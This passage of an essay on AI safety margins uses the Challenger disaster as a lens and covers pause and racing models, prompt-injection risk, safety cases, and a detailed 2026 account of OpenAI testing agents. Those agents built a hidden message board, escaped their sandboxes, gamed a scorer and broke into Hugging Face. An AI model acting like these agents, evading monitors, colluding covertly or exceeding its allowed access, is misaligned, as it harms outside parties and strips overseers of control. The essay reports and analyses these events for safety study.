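| Pauses for a year at the start | No | 70% |
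| Limits capability research to 7.7 percent of its computing power, down from 50 | No | 80% |
| Does its research with models that are 21 months old | No | 92% |

If safety research achieves nothing, holding development back throughout increases the risk. The early pause still helps slightly because the lab's computing power keeps growing while it waits, so the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause that began after about month 13 would increase the risk. The early pause's benefit depends on Gan's assumption that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, and it could disappear if catching up suddenly is more dangerous.

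Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and this limits what a government can promise. Suppose it wants to hold the monthly hazard below about 1.6 percent for each of three companies and delay development by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the state hazard of the last model has to fall by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and no rule could meet both limits.

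The results also rest on an assumption close to continuity. In Gan's main scenario, everything researchers learn from weak models protects against strong ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value, the year's pause in the table leaves a 31 percent risk instead of 15. In Yudkowsky's case, early research would give hardly any protection at the decisive level, because lessons from weaker systems fail there. Gan accounts for iterative deployment through another guess, that half of a lab's usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. Studying deployed models is Gan's example of such learning.

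Gan stresses that his numbers follow from judgments and are not estimates. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, far below 75 percent. The model counts danger only until the most capable system arrives, and assumes that labs obey the rules. It leaves out near misses and warning signs, so it cannot show how much a company would gain by stopping when something went wrong.

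### Why racing labs go faster

Labs may not slow down even when that would be safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs in the same scenario. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three, but a lab that arrives early is more likely to win a large commercial prize. Racing labs take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would extend development to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent. If the rule could delay them by only a year, the risk would be 47 percent.

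The gap arises because a racing lab demands a larger safety gain before it accepts another month's delay. Under the common rule, waiting a month is worthwhile if it lowers total hazard by 0.0025, the cost of receiving profits a month later. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so it requires a reduction three times as large, 0.0075. Fear of losing the prize adds another 0.075. The racing lab therefore waits only if a month lowers total hazard by about 0.083, 33 times what the common rule requires.

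Because Gan set the strength of the competition to make racing labs take 18 months, the model does not predict their speed. It is more useful for showing how labs respond to safety measures. In the model, if a rule made every lab spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall only to 54 percent, because the labs would also put more into capability research. The workers Rasmussen studied adapted to safety improvements in a similar way.

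Countries face a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause agreed by two rival countries, one six months behind the other. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But its computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after two years it could catch up in less than six months if it secretly resumed. Each country then has less time to detect cheating and respond. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months.

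### How an AI release differs from a shuttle flight

Challenger's joints had much in common with those on the 24 earlier flights, even though NASA had changed several parts of the boosters. But a new AI model is trained anew, sometimes by new methods, and may be able to do things that no earlier model could. Ten harmless releases are therefore more like the first flights of ten different rockets than ten flights of one shuttle. They provide some evidence about the company that built the models, but the rule of succession gives a poor estimate of the chance that the eleventh release will be harmless.

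People use a released model far more often than NASA flew the shuttle. If a company checks a million conversations and finds no serious harm, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3 in a million. For NASA's 24 successful shuttle flights, the upper bound on the failure rate was nearly 12 in 100. But the company's bound applies only to the same model in the same kinds of use. Even at a rate of 3 in a million, a billion conversations could include 3,000 seriously harmful ones.

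NASA could stop launching shuttles but could not call one back after its boosters had lit. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off at any time. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people can keep copies and alter them. Even a model on the company's own computers can have effects that nobody can undo. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of a programming contest only on an internal channel. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had seen the method, and several later records built on it.

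Unlike an O-ring, a model may also change its behavior because it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models took covert actions less often when they recognized a test.

The loss of Challenger fell most heavily on the seven people aboard and their families. A catastrophe of the kind Gan models would fall mostly on people who have no part in any AI company, so a company would tend to go further than those people would choose. Gan's common rule does not correct this tendency, because it is based only on what the labs stand to lose. A rule based on everyone's losses would put more weight on avoiding a catastrophe, though it would also have to include what customers lose by waiting. OpenAI has called for public consultation on major decisions about AGI. Challenger's astronauts could have objected if someone had told them what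 the engineers feared, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm may not know that a release is taking place.

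## Did success shrink the margins of AI developers in 2025 and 2026?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were repeating NASA's mistake. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* applies Vaughan's term to AI agents, systems that act for a user, for example by sending email or running code.

Rehberger's main worry is prompt injection. An agent reads web pages and messages as it works, and an attacker can plant a sentence in one of them that the agent follows as if it came from the user. Rehberger sees companies letting agents take serious actions based on such text. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies become less careful or stop having a person check, and they mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, already had the same worry. When he linked to the essay,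 he asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a well-publicized economic loss (Willison, 2025).

Their evidence is mostly observation and analogy. The passages Willison quotes describe vendors' practices in general terms, without naming a company that removed a human check or saying when it did so. But the statistical point holds. Suppose an agent obeys a planted instruction one time in ten, and one document in 100,000 contains one. After the agent reads 50,000 documents, there is a 95 percent chance that no attack has succeeded. An agent that never obeyed planted instructions would have the same clean record, so the record hardly helps to tell the two apart. If attackers then planted instructions in one document in 100, the first agent would obey about 50 of them in its next 50,000 documents.

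### Moves in both directions

If Rehberger is right, we should expect developers to loosen their safeguards after quiet periods. Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), made enough public decisions in 2026 to allow a rough check. The largest event of the year came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

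| Date in 2026 | Move | Effect on the margin | What it followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate | Looser | Competition |
| Disclosed 20 July | OpenAI suspends staff access to a long-running model, then restores it with more monitoring | Tighter | Failures caught early |
| Disclosed 20 July | OpenAI tunes that monitoring to interrupt staff less often | Perhaps slightly looser | Several weeks without serious trouble |
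| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests three days after agents crashed an internal service | Looser | A partial repair |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that all use of its Astra model with tools needs monitoring | Tighter | New capability |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | Tighter | The Hugging Face break-in and new capability |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days | Tighter | Another escape |
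| 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Tighter | Unauthorized behavior in a more persistent model |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training, without internet access | Tighter than before the pause | Repairs and tests |
| 9 November | OpenAI announces a system for stopping any research run | Tighter | The summer's failures |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use | Unclear | Unclear |
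| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Tighter | New capability, by its own account |

Anthropic's February decision is the clearest case of a company cutting a margin. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development if their safeguards fell short. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is closer to Rasmussen's account of work under economic pressure. It need not involve the overconfidence that Starbuck and Milliken describe, since a company can abandon a pause under competitive pressure while thinking the danger as great as ever.

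Only one move in the table clearly followed success. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI replayed some of the situations involved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored access and saw no serious evasion over the following weeks. It described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and kept adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

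This is fine-tuning in Starbuck and Milliken's sense, because OpenAI was making a working system more productive. OpenAI says the adjustments did not weaken the safeguards, which is possible if the monitor itself improved. Otherwise there is usually a trade-off between reducing interruptions and catching dangerous sessions. For example, if a monitor stops 100 sessions, five of which are dangerous, a less sensitive setting might stop 40 and catch four of the five. Staff would welcome the 60 fewer interruptions and might not notice the missed dangerous session for months.

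It is probably no coincidence that the one example is small and appears in a post about stronger safeguards. Companies have reason to announce pauses, but they don't announce that a team has stopped reading its agents' logs. Rehberger's argument is mostly about everyday choices like this, by customers as well as developers, so a table of announced decisions is a weak test of it.

The table also can't show how much the load on safeguards rose. Each more capable model puts more strain on the same safeguards, so a company has to strengthen them just to keep the same margin. The rows that record tightening may mean only that the companies were trying to keep up.

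### What OpenAI assumed was safe

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into software to decide what safeguards a release needs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how it ran these tests in summer 2026. Each agent was meant to work in its own sandbox, without internet access or contact with agents on other tasks. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it would hold. Because the tests were meant to reveal what the models could do, OpenAI left off much of the protection it gives released products.

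It also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* traces the trouble to 8 May, when an agent in training was mistakenly given a task that depended on files it could not reach. While trying to get them, the agent left a file in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and began using the service as a message board.

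On 26 May an agent used the same service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, removed the access that agents had gained and resumed testing on 7 July. The people leading the repair did not know how important the message board was, or that agents had been cooperating through it. By 8 July the agents had built another board and regained internet access.

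Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

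On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It traced the attack to its tests on 20 July, and on the same day published its account of the long-running model, in which it argued that limited and monitored use had let it catch problems early.

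Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were working on 898 hacking problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems discussed on the message board. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that it would accept those answers. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were guarding against.

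### Did earlier success cause it?

OpenAI had never extended the monitors to these tests, and nothing in its account suggests that it left them off because earlier tests had gone well. The margin shrank mainly because models became more persistent and put more strain on the sandbox. Earlier models had not probed the sandbox, so its clean record reflected a very weak test and could not have revealed the flaws that the agents found.

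Success did mislead OpenAI in another way, through training scores. In one training run, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into its testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. The score recorded only that the task was completed, much like NASA's count of safe returns. Such a mistake does further harm in training, because rewarding a behavior makes it more likely. OpenAI later found that agents had probed the limits of their environment increasingly often during a training run that helped produce the main model in the incident. It says the rewards may have contributed.

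The handling of the warnings looks more like Vaughan's structural secrecy than like overconfidence. The evidence was spread among different people, and those who repaired the service in July lacked the most important part. OpenAI had 46 days between the first unauthorized internet access and the break-in at Hugging Face, which is more warning than most safety systems give. It now says that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

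The incident partly supports Rehberger too, although no outside attacker was involved. One agent hesitated because it recognized that Hugging Face was a real company outside its task. It continued after another agent posted a go-ahead on the message board, treating text from a source with no authority as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness. Some other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

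### What changed, and for how long

After the incident, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet. It restored a restricted version fairly quickly and then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the run's restart to 28 August.

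The new monitoring applies to all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the staff on call needed a reason to stop. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

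IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that on 20 September another model, still in training, used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that the monitor caught the model contacting an outside chatbot. OpenAI appears to have stopped its main training runs the same day, whereas in July it had taken about a week to discover its role in an attack on another company, though the September escape was much simpler.

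During the 11-day pause, OpenAI set its own agents to break out of its research systems, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some of them escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, in systems with no live internet connection. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

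This test is AI developers' closest equivalent to pulling a cable sample until it breaks. It strengthened the sandboxes, but it also showed that sandboxes OpenAI had hardened since July still had serious flaws. It can't show how many flaws remain, and a more capable model may find some that the testing agents missed.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, which tracks every research task that uses its models. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer, so a stop order takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, frontier models stop until it recovers. The monitors can also order a stop without waiting for a person.

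By the end of November, the restrictions had lasted four months and had become stricter. That is too short a time to show that they will survive a long quiet period. NASA also restored its margins after Challenger, and it cut its safety staff again only after years of successful flights.

### Current practice against the six conditions

OpenAI gave a fairly detailed account of its tests before and after the break-in, so they can be compared with the six conditions for sound experimentation.

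| Condition | OpenAI's tests before the break-in | By the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping point set in advance | Staff judged each alert, and a run continued after one | Serious alerts stop the work unless staff can show they are false |
| Effects traced to one change | Nobody had compared the safeguards on these tests | One comparison, but many safeguards arrived together |
| Danger measured directly | Scores counted some break-ins as successes | Monitors look for attempts to get around the rules |
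| Harm shows promptly | OpenAI learned of its role after about a week | Faster, but OpenAI is still finding earlier incidents |
| Step can be undone | Staff could stop a test, but not recover what agents had taken | Staff can stop a run within 35 seconds, with the same limit |
| Those who would bear the loss have a say | Hugging Face had none | Still very little |

For the comparison in the second row, OpenAI reran the hacking tests with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that attempts to compromise its systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The model stayed the same, so the result isolates the effect of the setting. But OpenAI added isolation, monitoring and new training at about the same time, so a winter without incidents would not show which of these measures was responsible. If OpenAI later wanted to drop one to save money, it would have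 little evidence about which it could safely remove.

Delayed discovery may be the most serious weakness. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, after a broad review that followed the July incident. Anyone who had applied the rule of succession to the months before July would have counted some undiscovered failures as successes.

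Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI for research on future models. For a rough comparison, 46 days passed between OpenAI's first unauthorized internet access and the Hugging Face break-in. If that were the average delay, and delays were spread exponentially as in Liski and Salanié's model, harm would appear within 14 days in about a quarter of cases. One incident can't establish the average, though, and Anthropic could learn a good deal in two weeks by looking for early signs instead of waiting for harm.

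On behalf of the people who would bear the loss, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details of the incident, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. Such letters and subpoenas are ways to get answers after an accident. METR and Redwood examined the incident at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI limited their review to the week of 7 to 13 July.

### Safety cases for training runs

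OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, which includes training, as well as to deploy. OpenAI now asks for evidence of good behavior throughout training, and The Insider reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. OpenAI acknowledges that the process will slow its releases.

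A safety case for July's tests might have claimed that the agents could not harm anyone outside OpenAI because they could not reach the internet and could not work together. The message board that the team saw in late May would have been evidence against both of those reasons. If the rules had required a run to stop when a claim in its safety case failed, the tests would have stopped about six weeks before the break-in.

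A written case also lets reviewers check whether its parts are independent. If each of the two barriers had a 10 percent chance of failing, and they failed independently, both would fail 1 time in 100. But at OpenAI the message board and the route to the internet ran through the same internal service. If one flaw in that service defeated both barriers, they would fail together 1 time in 10. OpenAI has since been removing shared services that might be vulnerable, and it designs its networks so that one breach does not give access to the internet.

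The shuttle shows how such an argument can fail. Thiokol calculated a maximum for O-ring damage, and its test showed that a ring could survive slightly more. Together these made a small safety case, which NASA accepted. When a ring lost nearly twice that maximum, Marshall found an explanation for the damage at that joint and kept flying. A safety case limits risk only if someone is required to withdraw it when evidence contradicts it, and has the authority to overrule the people running the project.

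Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Learning more about the danger is a good reason to change them, but a stopping point is harder to trust if the company can move it between models.

### Learning, or a lower bar?

The developers present the pauses as evidence that they learn. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and accepted significant costs and delays to its research afterward. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for a public accident. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

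Anthropic's delay goes further, because by its account no incident prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his remark that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause in cases where it had no significant lead, yet in November it slowed down in a close race. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research runs continued.

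These decisions count against the strongest version of Starbuck and Milliken's claim, that margins keep shrinking until a serious failure interrupts them. OpenAI also suspended its long-running model after failures that did little damage. But Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing, and Anthropic's delay came four months after the industry's most public failure. A company can learn from a competitor's accident, and it is hard to say whether Anthropic would have delayed without one.

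Critics doubt that outsiders can tell whether a pause has achieved anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay about Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for training or will see the day it starts. Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. It kept shipping products in the meantime, releasing new versions of two of its models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. The essay accepts that there was some real delay, because Anthropic mentioned it in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, which Amodei says probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

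Whether work resumed at a weaker standard depends on the restart. OpenAI clearly restarted too soon on 7 July, since the agents had rebuilt their message board by the next day. The October restart is harder to fault, because OpenAI said that its systems were better isolated and more closely watched than before, and that its own agents had spent the pause attacking them. But METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

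OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed the earlier model to get more time to meet its safety criteria. The newer model may have met those criteria, or OpenAI may have lowered them. To tell which, an outsider would need both models' results on the same test of unauthorized behavior, judged against a threshold that OpenAI set before seeing either result.

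Employees may be better placed to notice a falling standard. An Axios report, summarized by Exame, drew on more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at the two companies. Staff described unreleased models that were more capable and harder to control, some of which might never be released. In the same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly argued for limiting the most powerful systems until reliable ways to control them exist. These doubts have reached senior people and the press, unlike those of the Thiokol engineers, which did not reach NASA's top officials. Neither company has agreed to a general halt.
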